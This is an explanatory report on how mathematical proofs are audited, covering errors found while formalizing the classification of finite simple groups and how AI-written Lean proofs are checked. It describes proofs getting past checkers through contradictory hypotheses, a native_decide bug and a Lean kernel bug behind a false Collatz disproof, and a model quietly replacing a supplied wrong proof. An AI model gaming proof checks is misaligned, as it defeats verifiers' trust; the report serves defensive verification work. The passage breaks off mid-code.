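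Much of the classification identifies an unknown group from the centralizers of its involutions. An odd-sized piece that appears only inside a centralizer makes this identification harder. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups with such a piece, so the proof can deal with them separately.

Axiom started from an argument that John Walter published in 1986. Walter asserted that applying a certain operation to a group in a restricted family always gives another group in that family. The operation lets an involution act on the group and picks out a simple group from the elements that the involution leaves unchanged.

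The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49). This group consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 over the number system with 49 elements, with each matrix treated as the same as its negative. The number system has a symmetry that sends each x to x⁷. Applying it twice gives x⁴⁹, which equals x in this system, so the symmetry is an involution. It leaves seven numbers unchanged, and the matrices with entries from those seven form the simple group PSL₂(7). Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, one less than a power of 2, so the operation leads out of the family.

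PSL₂(49) has 58,800 elements, which is tiny for this subject, and a specialist could have checked it by hand, but the flaw went unnoticed for forty years.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem itself is true. Axiom could have borrowed an argument from the second-generation proof, but according to Huxiu this would have added a huge number of new dependencies. Instead, the team consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and found a new approach based on a theory Solomon published in 1976. The agents then proved that, under certain conditions, the relevant simple groups are preserved when one compares particular subgroups. This new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", combined with known results, gave the version of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs.

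After finishing, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter argument that used only first-generation methods and didn't need the new theorem. So the gap was repairable, and experts in the 1980s might well have filled it if they had known about it.

The agents also found a false lemma in the work of Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith on quasithin groups, which had closed the best-known gap in the classification. The lemma states that two quantities are equal, but for SL₂(5), a group of 120 matrices, one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equation. The team had to extend an earlier argument and then rework the affected cases.

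In this case, a repair introduced a new error. It also shows the risk of relying on motivated readers. Zvonimir Janko had gone through all the critical places in these volumes looking for a missing group. He was right that no group was missing, but a reader with that aim could easily pass over a slightly wrong lemma.

### One problem per 440 pages

Thirty-four problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 441 pages. The articles in the proof average about 30 pages, so if each problem were in a different article, about one article in 15 would have one.

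That is worse than the invented figures used earlier to judge how secure the classification was, which implied about five gaps. If one gap in a hundred is fatal, the chance that none is fatal is 95% with five gaps and 71% with 34. Group theorists who were confident in the written proof were right, but their confidence was justified only if fatal gaps were rarer than one in a hundred or if they had reasons for it besides the proof.

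We can't determine exactly how rare fatal gaps are from the 34 repairs. Even if one gap in 20 were fatal, there would be about a 17% chance of finding none among 34.

The rate of one per 440 pages also leaves out the minor slips in the classification. If "hundreds" means 300, the agents found one slip every 50 pages. They may have missed some wrong arguments too, because formalizing a lemma requires a correct proof, but not necessarily the published one. An agent that quickly finds its own proof may not notice a mistake in the original.

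The number of pages is uncertain too. The 15,000 figure is a traditional estimate of the length of the whole proof, not a record of what the agents read. The plan that Cureton and colleagues gave the agents drew on 139 papers and books, and the finished project lists 715. If the agents closely followed only half of the 15,000 pages, those pages had one noteworthy problem per 220. About 1.2 million lines of the code came from another project, and Axiom's count may not include problems that project's team had already dealt with.

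Finally, the agents rechecked the literature as it stood in 2026, after decades of corrections, so the original referees must have left more errors than Axiom found. For example, the M̂22 gap can't be among the 34 because mathematicians had already found and filled it.

We also can't work out from the 34 problems how good the referees were, because nobody recorded how many errors they caught. Suppose that each article had one referee and that these 34 problems were the only ones left. If the referees caught 70% of such problems, the manuscripts would originally have had about 113. If they caught 90%, the manuscripts would have had 340.

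The rate is also a poor guide to other fields. The classification papers were unusually long and technical, thousands of pages of them arrived within a few years, and few people were qualified to read them. These are reasons to expect more errors than usual. But their authors included some of the best group theorists of the century, and the theorem was important enough for people to keep working on the proof after it appeared.

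### Rechecks of other sources

Nie and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, had formalized several of the classification's early theorems before Axiom began. Their project, FormaTheoria, produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months, and Axiom borrowed code from it. They describe defects in the published sources, including misprints, missing conditions, ambiguous wording, incomplete arguments and incorrect statements.

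They also had to deal with papers that were inconsistent with each other even though neither was wrong. Two authors might use the same name for different objects, or move between two versions of a definition without proving them equivalent. A referee who read only one of the papers would have had no reason to object. This is the weakness of divided checking again, and a count of errors per page misses such problems because they aren't on any single page.

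FormaTheoria also shows why it is hard to count errors automatically. When an AI system can't prove a published lemma, the lemma may be false, but the system may also have mistranslated it, overlooked a result that the author took for granted, or lacked the ability to prove it. In a pilot test, only six of ten items from the sources had been translated correctly into Lean before review. An unreviewed list of failures would therefore count many of the software's mistakes as the authors' errors. The cases of PSL₂(49) and SL₂(5) are more convincing because each comes with a counterexample that a group theorist can check without trusting the agents.

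The textbook on algebraic combinatorics that Gloeckle and colleagues formalized did much better. Their agents formalized all 340 definitions and theorems chosen as targets. If each target had a 1% chance of being false, the chance that none were false would be only about 3%. But a graduate textbook would be expected to have few errors, because it mostly contains results that people have known and taught for years. The book was also easy for the agents to follow, since its author wrote out complete proofs that rarely relied on other works. And because the agents were free to change the proofs, their success is stronger evidence that the book's theorems are correct than that its proofs are.

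Fermat's Last Theorem is a closer comparison with the classification. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had taken 11 days to formalize a complete proof in 13.4 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a separate formalization of the theorem, compiled and checked the code. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalization, because as far as he can tell it faithfully follows the early literature. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was correct.

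This is one expert's impression rather than a list of errata, but it is very different from Axiom's experience. The most likely reason is that number theorists had already gone over the proof many times. Anthropic's model followed a 1995 exposition in which Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor reorganized the argument so that other mathematicians could learn it. Nobody had finished a similar exposition of the classification.

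Formalizers generally prefer to work from later expositions of a proof. The team that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem (that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements) in Rocq worked mainly from two such expositions rather than the original 255-page paper of 1963. Such projects therefore provide evidence about how reliable a proof becomes after experts rewrite it, but little about what the original referees missed.

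### Many wrong arguments, few false theorems

When people or agents recheck long proofs, they find many mistakes in the arguments, but the main theorem is nearly always true. The proof of the classification had 34 noteworthy problems, and the Flyspeck team corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, but both results held.

One explanation is that experts have a good sense of what is true, independent of the written proof. They know examples and the neighbouring results a theorem has to agree with, and they have a feeling for what a method can do. Gloeckle and colleagues cite Buzzard's view that referees satisfy themselves that a paper's methods are powerful enough to give its main results, without checking every argument. A referee who works like this will often notice a theorem that is too strong to be true, but may miss an invalid step in the proof of a true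 one.

If this is right, false statements should be more common among technical lemmas, because nobody has an independent opinion about whether those are true. This matches what Axiom's agents found, since Walter's assertion and the lemma in the quasithin volumes were both false, although the theorems that relied on them were true. It is therefore more accurate to say that the literature contains few false headline results than that it contains few false statements.

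Mathematicians also test theorems by using them, but this can't explain very much here. A false theorem that many people rely on should sooner or later lead to a contradiction, and this must sometimes happen. But most uses of the classification would not have revealed a missing group, and few results depend on the Kepler conjecture, whose proof also had many errors. The explanation based on expert judgement applies to both cases.

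#### Exceptions

Vladimir Voevodsky warned from his own experience that mathematicians hardly ever check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. While lecturing at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, he discovered that a key lemma in one of his earlier papers was wrong and could not be repaired in its original form. He later recalled that a weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications. Using the result had not exposed the mistake because the applications never needed the part that was false.

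Voevodsky's other case doesn't fit the pattern. He obtained a result about describing spaces algebraically in 1989, and another mathematician proposed a counterexample in 1998. For 15 years, until 2013, Voevodsky did not accept that the result was false, though he was one of the best mathematicians in the field. Mathematicians' sense of what is true comes from experience with examples, so it is probably least reliable in new and very abstract areas, where there are few examples. Voevodsky lost confidence in people's ability to check complicated proofs and turned to proof assistants.

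The classification literature also contains a false theorem. John Thompson wrote a long series of papers on N-groups, which are groups whose local subgroups all break down into cyclic pieces. The main theorem was supposed to list every simple N-group, but it omitted one. In the last paper of the series, Thompson admits that earlier work on one case was faulty, "as I missed the group ²F₄(2)" and its simple subgroup of index 2, which contains half its elements.

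The repair supports Smith's argument that mathematicians could add a missing group to the classification without starting again. Thompson says the earlier papers needed only one change, adding the simple subgroup to the list. But this was an easy case, since the missing group was closely related to a known family.

#### A biased sample

False theorems may also be more common than these cases suggest, because people have mostly formalized famous results that experts already believed, such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Nobody is likely to spend a large computing budget on an obscure theorem. If obscure theorems are false more often, the existing formalizations would not show it.

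A better test would be to check all the recent papers from one journal. Buzzard's team did some of the groundwork in August 2026, when it released Lean statements of 50 theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in the 2020s and invited others to add more. According to Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, the team has formalized the statements of about a fifth of the papers the journal has published since 2020.

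The dataset doesn't measure errors yet. Alonso (2026) explains in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* that the project states the theorems without proving them. Writing a formal statement can expose an ambiguous definition or a missing hypothesis, but it can't show that a proof is correct.

Even if AI systems prove all 50 theorems, the result will be less informative than it sounds. If 2% of *Annals* theorems were false, a random sample of 50 would contain no false ones about 36% of the time. These 50 also aren't a random sample, because some theorems are much easier to state in Lean than others. And a system that finds its own proof has not checked the one the referees read. To measure refereeing, the system would have to follow the published proof and report every place where it had to depart from it.

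Buzzard expects machines to check the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics, and to flag any incomplete arguments. He calls his worries about its current state "paranoia", but says that some papers in his field assume results that are "known to the experts". Specialists gave similar reassurances about the quasithin case, and took more than twenty years to supply the proof.

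## What people must still check when a machine has checked the proof

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13.4 million lines long. Nobody has read all of it, and probably nobody ever will. The proof Wiles published in 1995 had 129 pages (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). Two more Lean proofs followed within about three months, one of the Riemann hypothesis (17 million lines) and one of resolution of singularities (4.5 million lines). Software can check every step of such a proof, but people must still check that it proves the theorem they wanted. This can take a minute or several weeks, depending on the theorem.

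On November 12, 2026, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about Lean code that supposedly proves a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can answer all of these except the first, which needs somebody who understands the mathematics.

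### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Statement matching is the human judgement that a formal statement means the same as the informal theorem. Buzzard illustrates it with a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It corresponds to `fermat_with_zero` below, where ℕ stands for the natural numbers and ∀ for "for all":

```
def fermat_with_zero : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

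def fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

def fermat_ordered : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x ≥ y → y ≥ z → z > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so `fermat_with_zero` is false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would reject any proof of it. This kind of error wastes time, but people discover it when nobody can prove the statement.

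`fermat_ordered` is more dangerous. Mathematicians often assume that x is at least y, because swapping the two doesn't change the equation. Someone who carelessly extended this assumption to z, making z no larger than x, would get a theorem that is trivially true, because zⁿ would then be smaller than xⁿ + yⁿ. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. So anyone comparing the formal statement with the original should look hardest for conditions and definitions that make the theorem too easy.

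The version called `fermat` is correct. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the final statement of Anthropic's proof, which is equivalent to `fermat`.

#### The classification's 5,600 lines

The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. The statement refers to every group on the list, and mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic ones. Their definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which around 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

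He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is written correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. This is partly right, though it sounds circular. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and Axiom's agents could not have proved it.

But a successful proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. Every finite group has the same structure as some group of matrices over a finite number system. If the definition of one family asked only for a group of matrices, every finite simple group would automatically be on the list, and the theorem would be as empty as `fermat_ordered`. A mistake that crude is very unlikely, because the agents would hardly have needed 43.1 million lines if they had made it. But a definition that was only slightly too broad could still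 cover one of the hard cases without anybody noticing.

At a minute a line, someone could read the 5,600 lines in 93 hours, a little more than the 80 hours that the most generous journal editors would allow for checking a 20-page paper. Reading the whole proof at that pace would take about 360 years of full-time work. Checkers could also follow Flyspeck's example and have Lean prove familiar facts about the definitions, such as the number of elements in each sporadic group.

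#### Code for a different theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in around 38 of those 290, or about 13%. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but it's risky to assume that a paper's main result is formally verified because the paper comes with Lean code.

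#### Definitions that nobody has to check

Definitions that appear only inside a proof don't need the same care. An important step in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is showing that certain elliptic curves are modular, meaning that each is linked to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Asher had AI agents compare the Lean code with the 1995 exposition it follows. The exposition defines modularity geometrically, in one version by a map from another curve onto the elliptic curve. The Lean definition requires the modular form's coefficients to match numbers found by counting points on the elliptic curve. The agents found no formal proof connecting the two definitions.

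A wrong Lean definition of "modular" would matter to someone who wanted to use the code to certify the exposition. It wouldn't matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Either a later step would fail or the proof would reach the right theorem by an unusual route.

#### Handing the match to a language model

Software is also taking over some of the work of checking that formal statements match their informal descriptions. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. Each entry needs a proof of any length, a short, readable Lean file containing the statements, and a description in ordinary language. A program checks that the proof establishes exactly those statements. A large language model then checks whether the statements appear to match the description. Tao stresses that these checks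 fall well short of peer review and strongly recommends that a person also review each submission.

FormaTheoria's pilot test showed that an AI translation into Lean can easily be wrong before people review it. A model that misunderstands a definition when writing the statement may well make the same mistake when checking it.

### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a proof, it runs all the tactics and sends the resulting proof terms to the kernel. Compiling is routine for a small project but can be a serious practical obstacle for a large one.

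Anyone can check a formal proof in principle, but Buzzard had to borrow hardware from Anthropic to check its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company had asked him to look at the proof before the announcement. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even there, Xena reports, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib.

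The new proof of resolution of singularities took several days to compile on an ordinary academic computer. A singularity is a point where a geometric object is not smooth, such as the sharp point of the curve y² = x³ at (0, 0). Setting x = t² and y = t³ describes the whole curve with a single number t, so a smooth line can replace the curve. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a smooth replacement always exists over number systems such as the rational or complex numbers. The new proof deals with positive and mixed characteristic, which involve number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0.

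The code's author is anonymous. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) say that they posted the code on December 6 with the sender's permission and made no mathematical contribution. They also posted explanations of some of the results, which a language model wrote by looking through the code while it was compiling. Bhatt and Kollár had only glanced at these explanations and don't guarantee that they describe the code correctly. To find out exactly what the 4.5 million lines prove, a geometer has to read the formal statements and the definitions behind them.

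### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem it is supposed to prove. If the author leaves the placeholder `sorry` where part of the proof should be, Lean only gives a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's discussion board, warned that an AI system might put contradictory assumptions before a theorem, where readers may overlook them. Any statement can be proved from such assumptions. He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

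*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug the company found in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was impossibly distant, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original text. The tactic `native_decide` lets a proof rely on compiled code, so a proof could establish that the same extract was both empty and not empty, and deduce Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

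Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks it puts beside a proved theorem, but the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a theorem assumes, showed an extra axiom from `native_decide`. The kernel had checked the proof correctly, since the theorem does follow from that axiom. The Lean team merged a first fix within about three hours of the report.

#### How a comparator works

Lean's reference manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially "malicious", in the same category as code that tries to trick the user. For these it recommends a program called Comparator, which needs two files. The challenge file states the theorem, imports only a trusted library, and has `sorry` in place of the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis it could be as short as this:

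```
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The solution file contains the real proof. Comparator checks that:

- the solution proves a theorem with the same name and exactly the same statement, including the definitions that the statement depends on;
- the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones;
- the kernel accepts the proof.

If an AI system changed the definition of the zeta function in its own files, the two statements would not match and the comparison would fail. A person therefore needs to read only the challenge file and any definitions it depends on that experts have not checked. Buzzard ran Comparator on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof passed.

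### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A comparator still relies on a kernel, and in July 2026 people learned that Lean's kernel had a serious bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

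Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug. Lean's users can build new kinds of data from old ones, such as a tree made of a point with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. The conversion dropped anything the definition mentioned but didn't really use, so the kernel never checked whether that part made sense. Putting nonsense there made it possible to prove anything.

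Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition, so a user could not trigger the bug by accident. The code had to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, rejects the suggestion that Lean should just forbid this, because an attacker could bypass the front end in other ways, so the kernel has to be safe by itself. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

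#### Why a second kernel did not help

The usual protection against kernel bugs is to run a second, independent kernel. The main one is nanoda. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false disproof, because of an unrelated bug. The disproof contained an expression that this version wrongly accepted, in a place that the official kernel didn't check.

The nanoda bug became public, and nanoda's developer fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

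Like independent referees, separate kernels are unlikely to all miss the same accidental error. The protection is weaker against someone searching for a proof that gets past every kernel, since they can combine one bug from each. Kernels that share code can also share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its handling of these definitions was copied from that kernel.

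#### Kernels with proofs of their own

A stronger protection is a kernel that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced two such kernels in October. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model within ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, this rules out errors in both con-leche's checking algorithm and Lean's logic.

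The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is slightly circular. But this would matter only if that proof happened to depend on a bug in the official kernel. A more likely problem is a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to have the same bug.

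Users can now run several kernels with one command, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection. He writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. It still makes sense to run several kernels, because AI models have become very good at finding such bugs and an extra check takes little effort. However, De Moura says that the current method of using outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, which include one proof of more than 50 million lines and proposed libraries of more than a billion.

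### Certifying the Riemann proof in a day

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on November 20, 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, so its checkers already had a list of what to check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his log as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| November 20, 16:43 | All 175,187 files have compiled without errors |
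| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel has rechecked every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepts the whole proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepts it after about 3 minutes, and finds that the statements match the challenge file |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean has accepted every file |
| November 21, 13:55 | The Lean and mathlib communities certify the proof |

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that its copy of mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, so the company's AI was involved in both the proof and these checks. But dozens of other people compiled the code, and the kernels were not Anthropic's. Some of the kernels ran on an exported file that contained only the finished proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

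*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement credited to the Lean community, goes through Buzzard's four questions and says that the communities "hereby certify" both the formal statement of the hypothesis and its proof. The people who certified the proof did so in a day without having read the argument, whereas the *Annals* panel on the Kepler conjecture could not give the same assurance after four years of work.

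#### Why the statement was easy to match

The zeta function is given by ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. With the conditions slightly rearranged, mathlib's version is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
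    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Two details of the formula are easy to get wrong. The natural numbers start at 0, so the formula needs n + 1 to make the list of exceptions start at −2. Lean also requires every function to have a value at every input, so `riemannZeta` has an arbitrary value at 1, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point from the theorem.

Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked this definition as part of mathlib, which made the match easy. It also mattered that neither Alpöge nor Claude had written the definition for this proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim, including the extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. The other 175,185 files contain only the proof.

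#### The 250,000 pages

Alpöge said in his announcement that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. He later called the figure a joke but did not withdraw the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes him as finding "big number extremely hilarious". According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), Alpöge apologized but said he hadn't made up the pages out of nothing. He seems to have deliberately let the document grow to an absurd length.

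One person working full-time would need between 7 and 120 years to referee even 60,000 pages, at the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers. But the certification covered only the Lean code, not this text.

### Long proofs and long statements

On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length and shorter than the code for the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The statements were identical to those in the original, so nobody had to match them again. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator confirmed the statements were identical and six kernels accepted the new proof, all in five hours.

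So the length of a formal proof affects how much computing a check needs, but hardly affects how much a person has to read. The reading depends on the statement and on how many of its definitions people have already checked:

| Theorem | Lines of Lean proof | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | One sentence about whole numbers |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million, then 76,000 | One sentence, using mathlib's zeta function |
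| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | None (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines of definitions |

The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is the most extreme case. In November 2026, someone proposed a Lean version of its statement for a public collection of conjectures. Mathlib lacked so many of the necessary concepts that the statement alone needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. Even if a proof took only one page, people would have more to read than they did for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they would have to check the code for the statement.

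Once experts have checked a definition and added it to mathlib, everyone can use it in later statements without checking it again. But AI systems can write definitions faster than people can check them. De Moura puts mathlib at 2.5 million lines and the much younger Tau Ceti at more than 3 million and growing fast.

Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are unusually easy to state, which is part of why they became famous. Much of modern mathematics is about objects that take a graduate student months to learn. If an AI system proves a theorem about objects it has defined itself, people will have no older definitions to compare with its own, and they will have to work out what the theorem means before they can judge its value.

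## Checking AI proofs that are written as ordinary text

Many AI-generated proofs are written as ordinary papers, some with Lean code, and someone still has to follow the argument. OpenAI released hundreds of them in 2026. So far, readers have found many mistakes in the arguments but few false main results. Rechecks of long human proofs had similar results. AI systems now do some of this reading, much faster than human referees, but they still miss many mistakes.

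Checking an AI proof written as ordinary text is familiar work. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents five new results about infinite-dimensional spaces, with proofs that came essentially from an AI model. None of the proofs has a formal version. The two authors read each one, checked that the theorems it cites apply, compared the result with the original question, and rewrote the argument, fixing minor mistakes. They report that many of the solutions the model presented as complete passed these checks. But they are also announcing the results, so this is more like an author's own check than a referee's.

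### The ten results of August

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalized the main results in Lean.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examine 18 reports on the ten chapters, all collected by August 27. They asked reviewers to state how much they had checked. They distinguish a confirmed error from a step that still needs justification, a missing step that a reader can restore, and a check too shallow to support a verdict.

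No confirmed error in any of the main results survived the audit. The reviewers had not reconstructed everything, however, as these examples show:

| Chapter | What reviewers worked through | What they accepted or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sphere-packing bounds | Signs, scaling and the main constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604 | Many of the analytic estimates |
| 2. Codes and packings | Numerical claims and overall structure | Steps that use representation theory |
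| 3. A group that finite permutations can't approximate | The construction | Whether results from other papers use the same conventions |
| 7. Finding the nearest point of a lattice | The main reduction and its exponents | Some abbreviated calculations |

The most serious reservation is about Chapter 8, on how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki call the check incomplete, which seems right, and sensibly refuse to average the two recommendations. The model's Lean code also covers this chapter, so the doubt is mainly about the written proof, not the theorem.

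An objection to Chapter 6 turned out to be wrong. The chapter is about playing many rounds of a game at once, and one lemma needs a condition on the average chance of losing another round after winning the rounds in a set D:

> average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) over the rounds i outside D > δ

Wᵢ means winning round i, and the bar over it means not winning that round. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The altered lemma looked false, and one could support the objection with a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Anyone who asks a language model to find errors in a PDF runs the same risk.

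Later papers provide a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's Chapter 7 theorem is that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of n^(1/400) of the nearest lattice point. Another author soon raised the factor to almost n^(1/8). If the definitions match, this stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, so someone who trusts the new proof doesn't have to trust the original. Two other papers reused the construction in Chapter 3, which is hard to do without understanding it. A follow-up to Chapter 8 settled a related question but did not check the compressed steps.

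The audit has obvious weaknesses. Its two authors organized the project and wrote the mistaken report on Chapter 6. The 18 reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. Calling the reviews "human" is also a slight overstatement, because the project accepted AI-led analyses that a person had checked and taken responsibility for. Still, the reports show much more clearly what remains unchecked than the *Annals* panel's 99% figure did.

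### The 722 papers of October

OpenAI's October release was far too big for an audit like this. The Xena post counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and elsewhere counts 290 theorems with code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's count of 377 results. Papers, theorems and results are different units, so dividing one count by another can be misleading.

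Xena reports that three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release had been retracted by mid-November, all because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. That is a rate of about 0.4%, but it includes only errors that somebody found and acted on, and nobody had read most of the papers closely.

Roughly 400 papers have no code, and about 38 theorems in the other papers have code that doesn't match them. If each of these theorems comes from a different paper, the main results of about 60% of the papers depend on the prose alone.

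Readers have concentrated on the most important results. One paper proves that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function. They would lie very close to 1 and would make prime numbers behave very strangely. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford got one from conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, reduced the argument to three pages. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, a referee could check three pages in 45 minutes to 12 hours.

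Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the simpler proofs, told the magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it more questions when he gets stuck. This is a good way to check a theorem, but like the older mathematicians who prove a lemma for themselves instead of reading the author's proof, Kerr may finish without knowing whether the original paper is correct.

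The same release contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers the relevant functions, so the theorem about Landau–Siegel zeros is secure even if every October paper on the subject contains a mistake.

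### Correct code beside a different proof

A paper's written proof can be wrong even when the paper comes with Lean code for its main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, starting with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this theorem and asked for a Lean version. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1.

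The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. A proof along those lines looks like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ -1) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
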